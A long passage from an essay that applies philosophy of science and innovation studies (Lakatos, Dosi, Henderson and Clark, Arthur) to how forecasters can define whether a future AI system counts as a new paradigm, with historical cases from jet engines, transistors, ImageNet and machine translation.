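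Karim would probably object to the item about the time of training, with some reason. Lakatos expected followers of a programme to know both that they would have to replace a model and roughly how. AI researchers in 2026 expected to need continual learning, but Hassabis counted it among the breakthroughs that might still be missing, so they did not yet know roughly how to achieve it. A forecaster could reasonably put "developers fix the weights before release" in the core, and the safety engineer with the one-off test would have to put it there.

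### What the companies kept in 2024

A disappointment came in late 2024, when Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and an early advocate of scaling, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off. Companies were already moving computation to reasoning models. OpenAI had released its first, o1, that September, and Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic released theirs within six months.

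These companies changed the reward and the division of computation between training and use, both of which the draft puts in the belt. They kept deep networks and gradient descent, which it puts in the core. The draft therefore passes, but the test was easy because hardly anyone had blamed gradient descent for the plateau, whereas some people did suspect Newton's law of gravitation in the case of Mercury. The companies also kept the transformer, which the draft puts in the belt, so a forecaster who relied only on what researchers refused to give up would put too much in the core. Since o1 came out before Sutskever's remark, it was probably a step in an existing plan more than a reaction to bad news. Lakatos thought a healthy programme behaves this way.

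The companies' attitude to scale is more informative. When one way of using more computation brought smaller gains, they looked for another. This suggests a third commitment, that developers should pursue ability mainly by adding computation. A forecaster who extrapolates computation should include this commitment in her hard core, but someone judging LeCun's dispute with the believers in language models doesn't need it. The commitment must be written as a description of the system, such as "it uses at least as much computation as the largest training run of 2026", and not as a claim about results, such as "scaling still works".

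The wording of the core would also have mattered in 2024. A forecaster who had listed "new ability comes mainly from larger pretraining runs" in 2023 might well have had to call o1 the start of a new paradigm. If she had listed the two commitments above instead, she would have counted o1 as part of the existing paradigm.

### Cores that change and cores nobody wrote down

The philosopher Larry Laudan thought Lakatos had made the core too rigid. In lecture slides contrasting the two, Godfrey-Smith (2020) says that Lakatos's hard core never changes. In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), Laudan replaced the programme with a looser "research tradition", made up of assumptions about what the world contains and how to study it. According to lecture slides from NYU, ideas can move in and out of a tradition's core, and a theory can leave one tradition and join another.

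Deep learning fits Laudan's description quite well. In 2012 its best-known successes came from networks trained on images labelled by people, so a researcher might have listed labelled data as part of the core. Ten years later the leading models got most of their training from unlabelled text, yet few people thought deep learning had ended.

Laudan may be the better historian, but his account is less useful for settling a question. Moser (1991), in *Scientific Rationality and Progress*, complains that Laudan is unclear about when a tradition remains the same one. Laudan allowed a tradition to have versions that contradict one another, but he also thought a scientist who breaks with its basic picture of the world has left it. A forecaster can avoid this difficulty by specifying "the core as of December 2026", which stays the same even if the field changes. The drawback is that after twenty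 years of gradual change, the answer may be "new paradigm" even though no researcher remembers a break. A forecaster with a long horizon should therefore keep the core very short.

Another objection is that people often recognise a core only in hindsight. Lakatos admitted that a hard core "develops slowly", through a long period of trial and error. Researchers also don't all agree on what they would refuse to give up. The astronomer Asaph Hall, for example, treated Newton's law of gravitation as open to change. In 1894 he proposed changing its exponent from 2 to 2.00000016 to account for Mercury's motion, though this later proved inconsistent with the motion of the moon. LeCun and Sutskever might write quite different cores for AI today.

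This would be a serious problem for a historian trying to discover the programme's real core, but a forecaster only has to choose one and publish it. If she chooses badly, the question will still have a clear answer, though people may care less about it. Suppose the first AGI keeps both commitments in the draft, but everyone agrees that its new form of memory mattered most. The answer "current methods were enough" would then be correct by the lists but rather misleading as history. Asking several researchers to write cores before the question opens would reduce the risk of a bad choice, and their disagreements would show which items need the most care.

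Lakatos also gives no rule for deciding whether two sets of ideas belong to one programme. His theory is a way to appraise programmes that someone has already picked out. Astronomers face a modern version of the puzzle about Uranus, because galaxies rotate faster than their visible matter would allow. Most astronomers add unseen dark matter, which resembles adding Neptune. A minority prefer to change the laws themselves, using a family of theories called MOND (modified Newtonian dynamics). *Methodological Reflections on the MOND/Dark Matter Debate* (2023) notes that people can dispute whether successive MOND theories form one programme in Lakatos's sense.

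The same thing happens in AI. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) puts a model's architecture in the hard core and its learned weights in the belt. Under that division, ordinary training changes the belt, and Lantern's mixture of attention and recurrence could count as a change of core. The draft above puts architecture in the belt. Nothing in Lakatos favours either division, because the paper's applies to a single model that learns and the draft's applies to a whole field that builds models. The forecaster has to choose between them based on the purpose of her question.

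The hardest objection to answer is that Lakatos's cores are sets of propositions that are true or false, such as "force equals mass times acceleration", while AI developers mostly share practices, such as training networks by gradient descent. Developers often use gradient descent without a theory of why it works so well. Masterman had noticed this about science in general, and argued that a paradigm, understood as a set of habits, can guide research before any theory exists.

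The draft gives part of the answer by writing each practice as a statement about the finished system. "Gradient descent has set most of the weights" is true or false of Lantern, and an auditor with the training records could check it. But examining any one system won't reveal some of the habits that unite the field. For example, researchers try an idea on small networks, plot how the loss falls as the networks grow, and use the curve to decide what to build next. A new method might satisfy both commitments and still make that habit useless. The economist Giovanni Dosi included such habits when he applied ideas from both Kuhn and Lakatos to technology.

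### Stalled programmes and replaced programmes

Lakatos meant his theory mainly for judging whether a programme is doing well, which is a separate question from whether it is still the same programme. The astronomical cases cover all four combinations of answers.

| | Succeeding | Failing |
|---|---|---|
| **Old core** | Le Verrier predicts Neptune | Le Verrier predicts Vulcan |
| **New core** | Einstein accounts for Mercury | Hall alters the law of gravitation |

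Le Verrier used the same laws and the same kind of remedy for both planets. If an astronomer in 1840 had forecast that Newton's laws would explain the motion of every planet, the forecast would have failed on Mercury while the core was still intact. For AI, Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind assume the outcome in the first column of the old core's row. The "wall" they worry about belongs next to Vulcan, and the paradigm shift they worry about belongs next to Einstein. People who argue about whether AI progress is slowing are comparing the columns, so their argument can't settle whether a later advance belongs in the top row or the bottom one.

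Verdicts about progress can also reverse while the programme stays the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that in 1974 Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's encouragement, argued that the programme explaining group differences in IQ scores by environment was degenerating. In 1987 James Flynn showed that scores had risen sharply between generations of the same populations, which heredity couldn't explain, and the environmental programme became the more successful one.

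Even when a programme is correctly judged to be "degenerating", Lakatos's rules don't settle when to abandon it. *String Theory and General Methodology; a Reciprocal Evaluation* (2009) concludes that the rules can defend both giving up a programme and sticking to it. Lakatos's friend Paul Feyerabend thought this made them almost indistinguishable from "anything goes". This criticism seriously weakens the rules as a guide for scientists or funders, but it matters much less for the two lists, which depend only on Lakatos's division between core and belt.

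### Moving an item after the event

If nobody has fixed the lists of what belongs in the core and what belongs in the belt, either side can protect a forecast by moving an item from one to the other. When a new kind of system succeeds, an optimist about current methods can claim that whatever changed was in the belt, while a pessimist can claim that it was in the core. In a 1973 radio talk, published as LSE's *Science and Pseudoscience*, Lakatos accused Marxists of something similar, explaining each failed prediction with an assumption invented afterwards.

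Moving a single item can be worth a lot. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the first system to pass the agreed test will keep both commitments in the draft core, and a 50% chance that it will keep both and also have weights that developers fixed before release. With Ruth's forecast at 80% and Karim's at 20%, their expected Brier scores depend on where the item about fixed weights goes:

| Fixed weights are | Chance of "current methods" | Ruth's expected score | Karim's expected score |
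|---|---|---|---|
| In the core | 50% | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Left to the belt | 80% | 0.16 | 0.52 |

With the item in the core, Ruth and Karim each have an expected penalty of 0.5 × 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.64, or 0.34. Moving it to the belt cuts Ruth's expected penalty by more than half and raises Karim's by about half, although neither has learned anything about AI.

This can happen in good faith. Lakatos himself changed a definition after seeing how it applied to a famous case. He had counted only previously unknown facts as novel, so Einstein's theory earned no credit for explaining the anomaly in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had known about for decades. Lakatos later accepted an amendment from his colleague Elie Zahar, under which a known fact can count as novel if the programme's core wasn't designed to explain it. The new definition is probably better, but anyone who had bet on the old one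 would have had good reason to complain.

The remedy is to publish both lists before the event and not change them afterwards. Karl Popper, whose views Lakatos was trying to improve on, similarly asked scientists to state in advance which observations would make them give up a theory. Lakatos thought this was too strict for science. He said that some of Newton's followers would have been as stumped by the demand as some Marxists were, and that a young programme may need decades to prove itself. But a forecasting question closes on a fixed date, and the people who answered it need a score, so Popper's rule suits forecasting even if Lakatos was right that it is too strict for science.

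Even though anything outside the core could count as a permitted change, the belt list is useful because the core contains vague words such as "most". If the belt explicitly allows training to continue after release, Karim can't argue in 2029 that Lantern's daily learning supplies most of its ability and therefore breaks the core. At least one prediction market already has both a core and a list of permitted changes.

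The forecaster can't foresee every change, so they also need a default for those on neither list. The simplest is to permit any change that leaves every commitment in the core true. Suppose Lantern's builders had used gradient descent to set 70% of its weights and a newly invented learning rule to set the other 30%. The new rule is on neither list, but Lantern would still count as a product of current methods because gradient descent set most of its weights. If gradient descent had set only 40% of them, Lantern would not count.

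## Adding criteria from the study of technology

Defining a paradigm's core as a list of facts about a finished system leaves out what the system's builders know how to do. Economists and historians of technology have studied this know-how more closely, because a company can own every drawing of a machine and still struggle to make it. They also compare whole devices built from parts, and an AI system is more like such a device than like a set of laws of motion.

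### Dosi's paradigms and trajectories

The economist Giovanni Dosi brought Kuhn's term "paradigm" into the study of industry in *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories* (1982). Some economists at the time explained new technology by what buyers wanted, others by what science had made possible. According to a summary by the STEPS Centre, a British research group, Dosi objected that the first explanation reduces progress to choosing among ready-made options, while the second leaves out economic activity. He thought economic and institutional pressures help select a paradigm, meaning a cluster of possible solutions to a problem that calls for particular knowledge, skills and experience.

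Cimoli and Dosi (1994), in *Technological Paradigms, Patterns of Learning And Development*, break a paradigm down into three elements, each of which has a counterpart in AI:

- **A specific body of knowledge.** Some of it is tacit, meaning that people can use it without being able to write it all down. AI engineers know, for example, how to rescue a training run that has become unstable.
- **Shared heuristics.** These are a community's habits for doing things and improving them, such as trying an idea on small networks and extrapolating the curve.
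- **A basic artefact that engineers progressively modify.** For chatbots in 2026, this was the transformer pretrained on text.

A few measures describe the artefact. For an aircraft, they include speed, range, take-off weight and wing loading (the weight per unit of wing area). A trajectory is the path of improvement along these measures while engineers work through the possibilities of the paradigm.

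The path tends to be regular partly because engineers inside a paradigm consider far fewer designs than they could. *Toward a systematic framework for research on dominant designs* (Murmann and Frenken, 2006) illustrates this with gliders from the Wright brothers' time. Early researchers had varied nine features, including the number of wings (from one to 80), their placement (three options) and the wingspan (20 options). Multiplying the options for all nine gives 12,960,000 possible gliders. Once designers settle four of the features, which have 80 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 2,160 combinations, only 6,000 gliders are left to explore. Another reason is that one improvement tends to create the need for the next. In Cimoli and Dosi's example, a faster machine tool needs different cutting materials, which lead to changes in other parts of the machine.

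Cimoli and Dosi draw from this the testable prediction that improvement should follow a regular path even when market conditions change, and that breaks in the path should coincide with radical changes in the body of knowledge. Dosi, Orsenigo and Sylos Labini (2002), in *Technology and the Economy*, give Moore's law as the most famous example of a regular path, citing the steady exponential growth of both transistors per chip and clock speed.

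Within a few years clock speeds had almost stopped rising, because faster chips ran too hot. Chipmakers kept their silicon transistors and put several processors on each chip. Clock speed, one of the two measures, had broken from its trend without anything most engineers would call a new body of knowledge. Dosi and colleagues wrote only that breaks are "mainly" correlated with new paradigms, so this exception doesn't refute them. But a forecaster can't infer a new paradigm from a broken trend, and has to check separately whether the knowledge has changed. Otherwise she would be explaining the break by a paradigm she had inferred from it, and no evidence could count against her prediction.

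### Changed parts and changed links

A smooth trend can be just as misleading. *Architectural Innovation* (Henderson and Clark, 1990) studies changes that looked minor but still ruined experienced companies. It separates a product's components from the links between them, which are the ways the parts work together. A component is a distinct part that embodies a design concept. For example, the motor of a room fan embodies the idea of turning the blade by electricity. Henderson and Clark call the pattern of links the product's "architecture", a broader meaning than in AI research, where the word refers to the layout of a neural network.

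| | Design concepts reinforced | Design concepts overturned |
|---|---|---|
| **Links unchanged** | Incremental: a better blade for a ceiling fan | Modular: a digital dialling device replaces an analogue one in a telephone |
| **Links changed** | Architectural: a portable fan instead of a ceiling fan | Radical: central air conditioning instead of fans |

They stress that these are matters of degree, so an advance can lie between two boxes.

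Architectural changes are easy to miss. Kasper Instruments made aligners, machines that shine light through a patterned mask to print circuits on a silicon wafer. In its main product, the mask touched the wafer, but from 1973 Kasper also sold a machine that held the two slightly apart to reduce damage. The part that set the gap now mattered far more, because it had to keep the mask exactly parallel to the wafer, which it could do only if it worked well with the rest of the machine. Kasper modified its old mechanism slightly and blamed customers' processing for the poor results. When Canon released a machine with a redesigned mechanism, Kasper's engineers examined it and called it "merely a copy" of their own, and Kasper left the industry in 1981.

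The aligner industry went through four architectural changes, and the leading company lost its lead each time. Meanwhile, the smallest feature an aligner could print shrank from at least 15 microns to less than half a micron, while the basic optical concepts stayed the same. Smaller features allow more transistors on a chip, so aligners contributed to the smooth curve of Moore's law even as their industry went through these upheavals.

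An expert could misjudge Lantern in the same way. Its builders used gradient descent and a large user base, both familiar in 2026, but linked them so that people's use of the system changes its weights. An engineer at a rival company who checked only the parts might well call Lantern a copy.

### Dominant designs and lost skills

*Technological Discontinuities and Dominant Designs* (Anderson and Tushman, 1990) describes a cycle in which a breakthrough starts a period of competition between many designs, one design wins, and small improvements follow until the next breakthrough. Early cars ran on petrol, steam or electricity, and were steered with wheels or tillers. After the petrol car won, engineers stopped reconsidering those choices with each new model.

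As Murmann and Frenken report, Anderson and Tushman count a design as dominant if it accounts for more than half of new sales, or of new installations for an industrial process, and keeps that share for at least four years. This test is exact but slow. If Lantern's design passed half of new sales in 2029, nobody could confirm it as dominant until 2033, so a question that closes in 2030 needs another test.

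Anderson and Tushman also distinguish breakthroughs that build on an industry's existing skills from breakthroughs that make those skills obsolete. A stronger mainspring calls on a watchmaker's usual skills, while a quartz watch makes many of them unnecessary. Anderson and Tushman expected established firms to start the next dominant design after the first kind of breakthrough, and newcomers to start it after the second. This suggests looking at which companies lead after an AI advance. But the answer can be misleading, because newcomers took over the aligner industry even though the design concepts stayed the same. Henderson and Clark explain that after an architectural change, what a company knows about components is still useful, but some of what it knows about linking them is obsolete.

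### How far up to look for a new principle

The economist W. Brian Arthur would not count any of the aligners' four changes as a new technology. In *The structure of invention*, Arthur (2007) argues that every technology uses some reliable effect for a purpose, and he calls the idea of using the effect in that way its base principle. Radar, for example, uses the effect that metal objects reflect radio waves, and its base principle is using the echoes to find aircraft. Arthur defines a radically new technology as one that serves an old purpose with a new principle. Radar fits this definition because people in the 1930s could already detect approaching aircraft by listening for them.

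Arthur rejects looser tests based on a change in purpose, in components or in how the components fit together, because personal computers change in all these ways and are still personal computers. James Watt's steam engine, which added a separate condenser to Thomas Newcomen's, was an improvement by his definition and not an invention. Arthur adds that an improvement can matter more to the economy than an invention, so transforming the world wouldn't show that Lantern works by a new principle.

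Arthur admits that there are grey areas, and many of them come from how generally someone states a technology's principle. He describes the principle of a clock as counting the beats of a stable frequency, which covers both pendulums and quartz crystals. Under that description, the quartz watch was not a new technology, even though it made many skills obsolete. Someone who described the principle as "counting the swings of a weight" would have concluded that it was new.

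Murmann and Frenken compare designs by their operational principles, at several nested levels. An operational principle, a term they take from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, describes how the parts of a device interact to do its job. An aeroplane gets lift from its wings and thrust from a propeller or jet, a helicopter gets both from its rotor, and a rocket needs neither wings nor a propeller. Aeroplanes divide further into propeller planes and jets, which work by different principles, and propeller planes divide again into those with piston engines and those with turboprops. Two designs can therefore be the same at one level and different at the next one down. The levels range from one so coarse that all artefacts count as the same to one so fine that no two do.

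The broad, middle and narrow definitions of the AI paradigm are nested in the same way, so a deep network that learns only from video shares the broad and middle paradigms with today's models but not the narrow one.

Murmann and Frenken also propose identifying the core components by counting how many of the product's functions change when a component changes. They call this number the component's pleiotropy, after the term in genetics for the number of traits a gene affects. Components with high pleiotropy are the core, and replacing them is a paradigm shift.

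Suppose a forecaster lists five things that users notice about a chatbot: accuracy, cost, speed, politeness and the length of document it can handle. Replacing its attention layers might affect four of them, all except politeness. Changing the reward used in tuning might affect only two, accuracy and politeness. With a cut-off of three items, attention belongs to the core, which pushes the forecaster towards the narrow definition. But if she treats cost and speed as one item and leaves out document length, attention affects only two items and is no longer part of the core. The method makes her reasoning visible, but she still has to choose the list and the cut-off.

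### Five questions for comparing two systems

Together, these accounts suggest five questions to ask about a new system. The answers for Lantern are at the middle level and include two further details: rivals matched it within five months, and buyers compared it on the usual tests plus a test of long-term memory.

| Question | Evidence | Lantern |
|---|---|---|
| Is the operating principle the same? | The training method and network design, set against a one-sentence principle written in advance | Same |
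| Are the core components the same? | A parts list, and experiments that remove or replace each part and measure the lost ability | Mostly the same |
| Are the links between them the same? | Diagrams of how data flows in training and use, and trials of old parts in the new system | Different |
| Does existing know-how carry over? | How long experienced rivals take to match the system, and what they have to relearn | Same |
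| Is improvement still measured on the same dimensions? | What builders try to improve and what buyers compare | Mostly the same |

Someone outside the leading companies needs to answer the question about links, given the mistake Kasper's engineers made. That person will also need more access than the other questions require, since a company can publish a parts list without revealing how the parts interact.

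Know-how is the hardest to measure. Dosi and Nelson (2009), in *Technical Change and Industrial Dynamics as Evolutionary Processes*, note that copying a technology is often slow and expensive even with a good written template, because so much of the knowledge is tacit. A delay before rivals copy an advance therefore doesn't by itself show that their skills have become obsolete. A forecaster can compare it with the delay after an advance she already classes as ordinary. Three rivals of OpenAI released reasoning models within six months of o1, so five months for Lantern looks unremarkable, while three years would suggest that rivals had much to relearn. She would have to rule out secrecy or a shortage of chips as the cause.

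The dimensions of improvement have changed if the old measures no longer help to predict which system people will choose. A change in how much weight buyers give each measure isn't enough. Buyers who switched to the aligner with a gap accepted slightly coarser patterns in return for more usable wafers, but they had already cared about both.

### When the answers split

Lantern gets four answers of "same" and one of "different". Whether it belongs to the same paradigm depends on the rule for combining these answers, which the forecaster should choose before anyone builds the system. The invented probabilities below show how much the rule matters.

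| First system to pass the agreed test | Chance | Answers of "same" | Same paradigm if the principle decides | Same if at least three answers agree | Same if all five must agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A larger model of the 2026 kind | 25% | 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lantern | 35% | 4 | Yes | Yes | No |
| A deep network for video that keeps only the principle | 20% | 1 | Yes | No | No |
| An evolutionary search over programs | 20% | 0 | No | No | No |
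| **Total chance of "same paradigm"** | | | **80%** | **60%** | **25%** |

Ruth's forecast of 80% is exactly right under one rule and more than three times too high under another.

The five questions overlap. A new principle usually brings new components, new links and new skills, so a majority vote would count one change several times. It would also give equal weight to questions that matter unequally for a given purpose. It is usually better to choose one deciding question to suit the purpose and publish the other four answers beside the verdict.

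The safety engineer should decide by the links, because Lantern's connection between use and weights defeats her one-off test. Someone judging LeCun's dispute with the believers in language models should ask about the principle, stated at the narrow level. The forecaster who extrapolates a trend should first ask whether the dimensions are continuous, since otherwise she has no curve to extend. The clock-speed example shows that continuity still can't guarantee the rate. "Mostly" also needs a number, so she might treat the components as the same if at least half of the network's layers are of a kind in use in December 2026.

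### Loose definitions and hindsight

Critics can fairly object that scholars have applied these concepts loosely and mostly after the event. Murmann and Frenken reviewed the empirical studies of dominant designs and found disagreements over definition, level of analysis, timing, causes and the range of industries covered. Even William Abernathy, who helped to found the field, changed his level of analysis. He identified the petrol engine as the car industry's dominant engine design in 1902 and the V-8, a kind of petrol engine, as dominant in the 1930s. Cimoli and Dosi acknowledge that paradigms, regimes, guideposts and dominant designs overlap heavily, and think the names are "not so important". That is reasonable for an economist explaining the past, but Ruth and Karim's scores depend on what the name covers.

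Dosi's original theory wasn't built for prediction either. The STEPS Centre notes that he could offer no mathematical model for predicting a particular paradigm and accepted that his analogy between science and technology might be tenuous. Anderson and Tushman thought people could recognise a dominant design only in retrospect, though other scholars disagreed.

One defence of the concept is that it has been useful, but a vague concept can be useful without helping anyone settle a forecast. *Technological paradigms* (von Tunzelmann, Malerba and colleagues, 2008) credits the concept with explaining the strengths and weaknesses of the theories based on science and on demand, and with changing what policymakers and managers pay attention to.

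Formal definitions, such as Murmann and Frenken's count of functions, are a more direct answer. *Technological Paradigms and the Measurement of Innovation* proposes another, designed to fit the Kuhnian view that progress happens only through abrupt paradigm shifts. That view is hard to reconcile with Dosi's trajectories, along which engineers make progress for years without any shift, so the paper and Dosi seem to use "paradigm" for different ideas. A formal definition is unambiguous, but it may still not be the one a forecaster needs.

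Murmann and Frenken's advice to researchers is more useful here. They recommend fixing the time interval and the level of a comparison, and stating what would be one level finer and one level coarser. A question-writer using the middle definition could say that she is comparing deep networks trained by gradient descent, that "transformers" would be one level too fine, and "all learning and search" one level too coarse. As with the hard core, she should compare Lantern with the systems of December 2026, not with its 2028 predecessor.

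## Trying the criteria on past changes of technology

A judge has to answer the five questions about Lantern without knowing how engineers will eventually regard it. We know how older changes of technology turned out, so we can check whether the questions (about operating principle, core components, links, know-how and dimensions of improvement) would have led to a sensible verdict, and how early.

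### From piston engines to jets

In 1930 almost every aeroplane flew the same way. Burning fuel pushed pistons, which turned a propeller that threw air backwards. A turbojet has no pistons or propeller. A spinning compressor squeezes the incoming air, fuel burns in it continuously, and the hot gas turns a turbine that drives the compressor. The gas then rushes out of the back and pushes the aircraft forwards.

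A few engineers gave up on piston engines while those engines were still improving. In *The Origins of the Turbojet Revolution* (1980), the historian Edward Constant explained this with what he called a presumptive anomaly. This arises when science implies that the present technology will fail under some future conditions, or that a very different one would do better. An ordinary anomaly, such as Mercury's orbit, is a failure that has already happened. Aerodynamics implied that propellers would lose efficiency as their tips neared the speed of sound, although the airliners of 1930 flew too slowly to be much affected.

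Other calculations favoured the propeller. In March 1922 Edgar Buckingham, in *Jet Propulsion for Airplanes*, worked out that at 250 miles an hour a jet would burn about four times as much fuel as a propeller engine doing the same work. He saw no prospect that a jet of this sort would be of practical value, "even for military purposes". In his own tables the jet's disadvantage shrinks with speed, from about ten times the fuel at 100 miles an hour to about three times at 350. But he assumed that propellers would be 70% efficient at any speed, which left out the loss of efficiency at high speeds that later made jets attractive. He also assumed that a piston engine would drive the compressor, so the machine he analysed wasn't a turbojet. That kind of jet never came into general use, so he was roughly right about it.

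Many American researchers applied his conclusion to jets in general, and Schubauer (1930) cited it eight years later. According to *Exploring Unknown Technology*, a history of the US government's Langley aviation laboratory, engine experts there turned down a naval officer's proposal for a gas-turbine jet in the late 1920s. The engineer in charge allowed a possible exception only for very fast military aircraft. Frank Whittle (1945) recalled in *The Whittle Jet Propulsion Gas Turbine* that critics in Britain raised a different objection. They argued that turbine materials couldn't stand enough heat to leave much useful power after the losses in the turbine and compressor. Whittle thought they had wrongly assumed those losses were inevitable.

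Langley reopened the question in January 1939, when the fastest aircraft were having trouble near the speed of sound. British and German engineers had been running turbojets on the ground since 1937, and a German turbojet flew in August 1939. Negrel (1989), in *Missed Opportunities*, partly blames the strategy of Langley's parent body of getting the most out of existing technology.

By the checklist, the turbojet was a clear break in principle and in links, while the dimensions of improvement (speed, altitude, weight and fuel use) stayed the same. Know-how is harder to judge. *Resource reallocation across successive systemic innovations* (Cattani et al., 2024) describes how Rolls-Royce moved engineers from piston engines to jets, including one who had worked on superchargers, the compressors that force extra air into a piston engine. Rolls-Royce is still among the three leading makers of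 jet engines. In the United States, outsiders such as General Electric and Westinghouse took the lead, but *Early Gas Turbines* (2012) attributes this to the Army Air Corps's belief that the big engine makers were too busy with wartime production. Judging know-how by which companies led would therefore suggest continuity in Britain and a break in the United States, even though the engines were much the same.

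People classed the jet as a new kind of engine from the start. Buckingham was already treating it as a separate method in 1922, though he remarked that a propeller's stream of air is also a sort of jet. People disagreed about whether jets would ever be good enough, and for airliners that argument lasted into the 1950s. In 1934, five years before the first jet flight, a forecaster could have asked whether the first official speed record above 600 miles an hour would go to an aircraft with a piston engine and a propeller. The answer came in November 1945, when the Gloster Meteor, a British jet, set that record. The question would have had a clear answer even if a turboprop had set it, because a turboprop has a propeller but uses a gas turbine instead of a piston engine to turn it.

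### From vacuum tubes to fin-shaped transistors

Some changes in electronics went much deeper than others. A vacuum tube controls a stream of electrons crossing an empty glass bulb. A transistor, which physicists at Bell Labs first demonstrated in December 1947, controls a current inside a solid semiconductor. In 1958 and 1959, Jack Kilby and Robert Noyce worked out how to make a whole circuit, including its transistors and connections, in a single piece of semiconductor. Flat transistors later leaked too much current as they shrank, so in 2011 Intel announced transistors whose channel stands up from the chip like a fin, with the controlling gate on three sides.

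Meanwhile, the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, in line with Moore's law. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,300 transistors in 1971, and its first processors with fin-shaped transistors had about 1.4 billion in 2012. The count therefore doubled 19.2 times in 41 years, or once every 2.1 years. Apple's M1 chip, which also uses fins, had 16 billion transistors in 2020, which gives a doubling time of 2.3 years since 2012. The change in transistor shape can't be detected from this growth curve.

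Under the checklist, the break comes much earlier, between the tube and the transistor, which work by different physical effects. The integrated circuit kept the transistor but changed how the parts were joined, so it was an architectural change in Henderson and Clark's sense. The fin changed the shape of one component. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), the inventor Ray Kurzweil plotted computation per dollar back to 1900 and named five paradigms: electromechanical machines, relays, tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Under the checklist, the transistor is also a new paradigm, but the integrated circuit is not.

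A finer definition of the principle would add a break that Kurzweil leaves out. Most chips of the 1960s used bipolar transistors, in which a small current controls a larger one. By the 1980s, most chips used field-effect transistors, in which a voltage opens or closes a channel. The physical principle had changed, but people outside the industry hardly noticed.

Reactions at the time were a poor guide to how deep a change was. In 1948 the *New York Times* reported the transistor in a column of radio news on page 46. Kilby later recalled critics who expected too few integrated circuits to work. Their concern was reasonable, because if nine transistors in ten are good, only about 12% of circuits that need twenty of them will work (0.9²⁰). By contrast, Intel announced its fins as a reinvention of the transistor.

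The fin also shows why Constant's idea is an incomplete test for new paradigms. Researchers at Berkeley developed it in the late 1990s because they expected flat transistors to fail below a certain size. This was a presumptive anomaly as clear as the propeller's, but the solution was still a transistor. So even when engineers foresee a limit, we don't know whether they will get past it with a new kind of technology.

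Transistors were clearly different from vacuum tubes from the start, and a forecaster in 1942 could easily have asked whether amplifiers would still pass electrons through a vacuum. People still disagree about whether the integrated circuit was a new paradigm, because some compare the devices and others compare how manufacturers make them. For a forecaster in 1953, the answer would have depended on whether she defined the current paradigm as "transistors" or "separately made transistors wired together". She had some warning that the wording mattered, because the British engineer Geoffrey Dummer had predicted in 1952 that electronics would be built in a solid block without connecting wires. A forecaster in 2006 could have read published papers about transistors with fin-shaped channels and listed them as a change allowed within the paradigm.

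### Image recognition in 2012

The ImageNet challenge was a yearly contest in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. Entrants in 2010 and 2011 typically used hand-designed features, such as counts of the edges pointing in each direction within a patch of the image, and trained a fairly simple classifier on them. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (Dotan and Milli, 2020) reports that the best error rate in those two years was 25.8%. AlexNet, the only deep network in the 2012 contest, learned its features from the pixels by gradient descent. Its error rate was 16.4%, about ten percentage points lower than the runner-up's. By 2014 nearly every entry used deep learning.

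Under the middle definition, this change broke with the earlier technology in its principle, its components and the links between them. But entrants still competed on error rate, and their experience with training data remained useful even as their skill at designing features lost value.

LeCun and two other pioneers of deep learning later said that until the 2012 ImageNet contest, mainstream researchers had largely forsaken the type of network AlexNet used. But Dotan and Milli point out that Jürgen Schmidhuber's team had won four computer vision competitions with deep networks of this kind between May 2011 and 20 September 2012, ten days before the contest. A judge who looked only at designs could therefore have announced a new paradigm in 2011, but it only became clear around 2014 whether the field would switch.

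Dotan and Milli attribute the difference in impact partly to the size of the contest's dataset. The 2010 ImageNet challenge had about 1.46 million images, while PASCAL VOC, the better-established contest, had fewer than 20,000 that year. Deep networks usually need more data and computation than rival methods, and the graphics processors that suit them were becoming available. After 2012, researchers increasingly measured progress in settings with plentiful data and computing power. Software and chip companies then built tools for deep learning, which strengthened it further. Dotan and Milli argue that this way of comparing methods involves value judgments, because it favours rich companies, mass data collection and heavy energy use. Someone who cared more about privacy, or about learning from small datasets, might have ranked the methods differently.

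Their argument casts doubt on the claim that results alone proved deep learning better, but it doesn't show that the ImageNet result was biased. The organisers had set the task before any deep network entered, and AlexNet won by a large margin on a measure that its rivals had accepted. A forecaster's choice of contest can still decide her answer. ImageNet didn't exist in 2007, so a forecaster that year would probably have chosen PASCAL VOC and asked whether its 2012 winner would still use hand-built features. The winner did use them, so her question would have had a clear answer of "same paradigm" in autumn 2012, which most people now give as the start of the new paradigm.

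### Two changes in machine translation

Phrase-based systems, which dominated machine translation in the 2000s, split a sentence into short phrases, look up possible translations in a table learned from bilingual text, and search for the most probable combination. A neural system uses one network trained to read a sentence and write its translation. Researchers usually score translations with BLEU, which rates how closely the wording matches human translations on a scale from 0 to 100.

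The lecture slides *Attention & Transformers* give scores for English to French translation in 2014. A standard phrase-based system got 33.3 and five neural networks working together got 34.8, but a single network with attention got only 26.75. The best phrase-based entry in that year's translation contest got about 37. An informed person could therefore have doubted that neural translation would win, but could hardly have denied that it worked by a different principle.

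In September 2016 Google announced that it had switched its Chinese-to-English translation service to a neural system. It reported that the new system made about 60% fewer errors on average in tests on several language pairs. More languages followed within months, so settling on the label took about two years. In 2011 a forecaster could have asked whether Google would still be assembling its translations from a table of phrases five years later. To answer the question, she would have needed Google to publish the system's design, which it did.

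Some ideas survived the change from statistical to neural translation. The slides trace attention back to the statistical systems of the early 1990s, which matched each word with its counterpart in the other language. Attention replaced those fixed matches with adjustable weights that gradient descent could train. Someone who considered only attention might have called neural translation a refinement of the older systems.

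Google's 2016 translation system was a recurrent network with attention. In *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), Ashish Vaswani and seven colleagues introduced the transformer, which kept the attention and removed the recurrence. A recurrent layer processes a 100-word sentence in 100 consecutive steps, and information from the first word has to pass through all of them to reach the last word. In a transformer layer, information can pass directly between any two words, so a graphics processor can handle the whole sentence at once. But the layer compares every word with every other, so 100 words require about 10,000 comparisons and 1,000 words require about a million.

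The largest transformer in the paper trained for three and a half days on eight graphics processors. It scored 28.4 on English-to-German translation, two points above the best earlier result, and 41.8 on English-to-French. For French, it used about a sixth of the training computation that Vaswani and colleagues estimated for Google's 2016 system.

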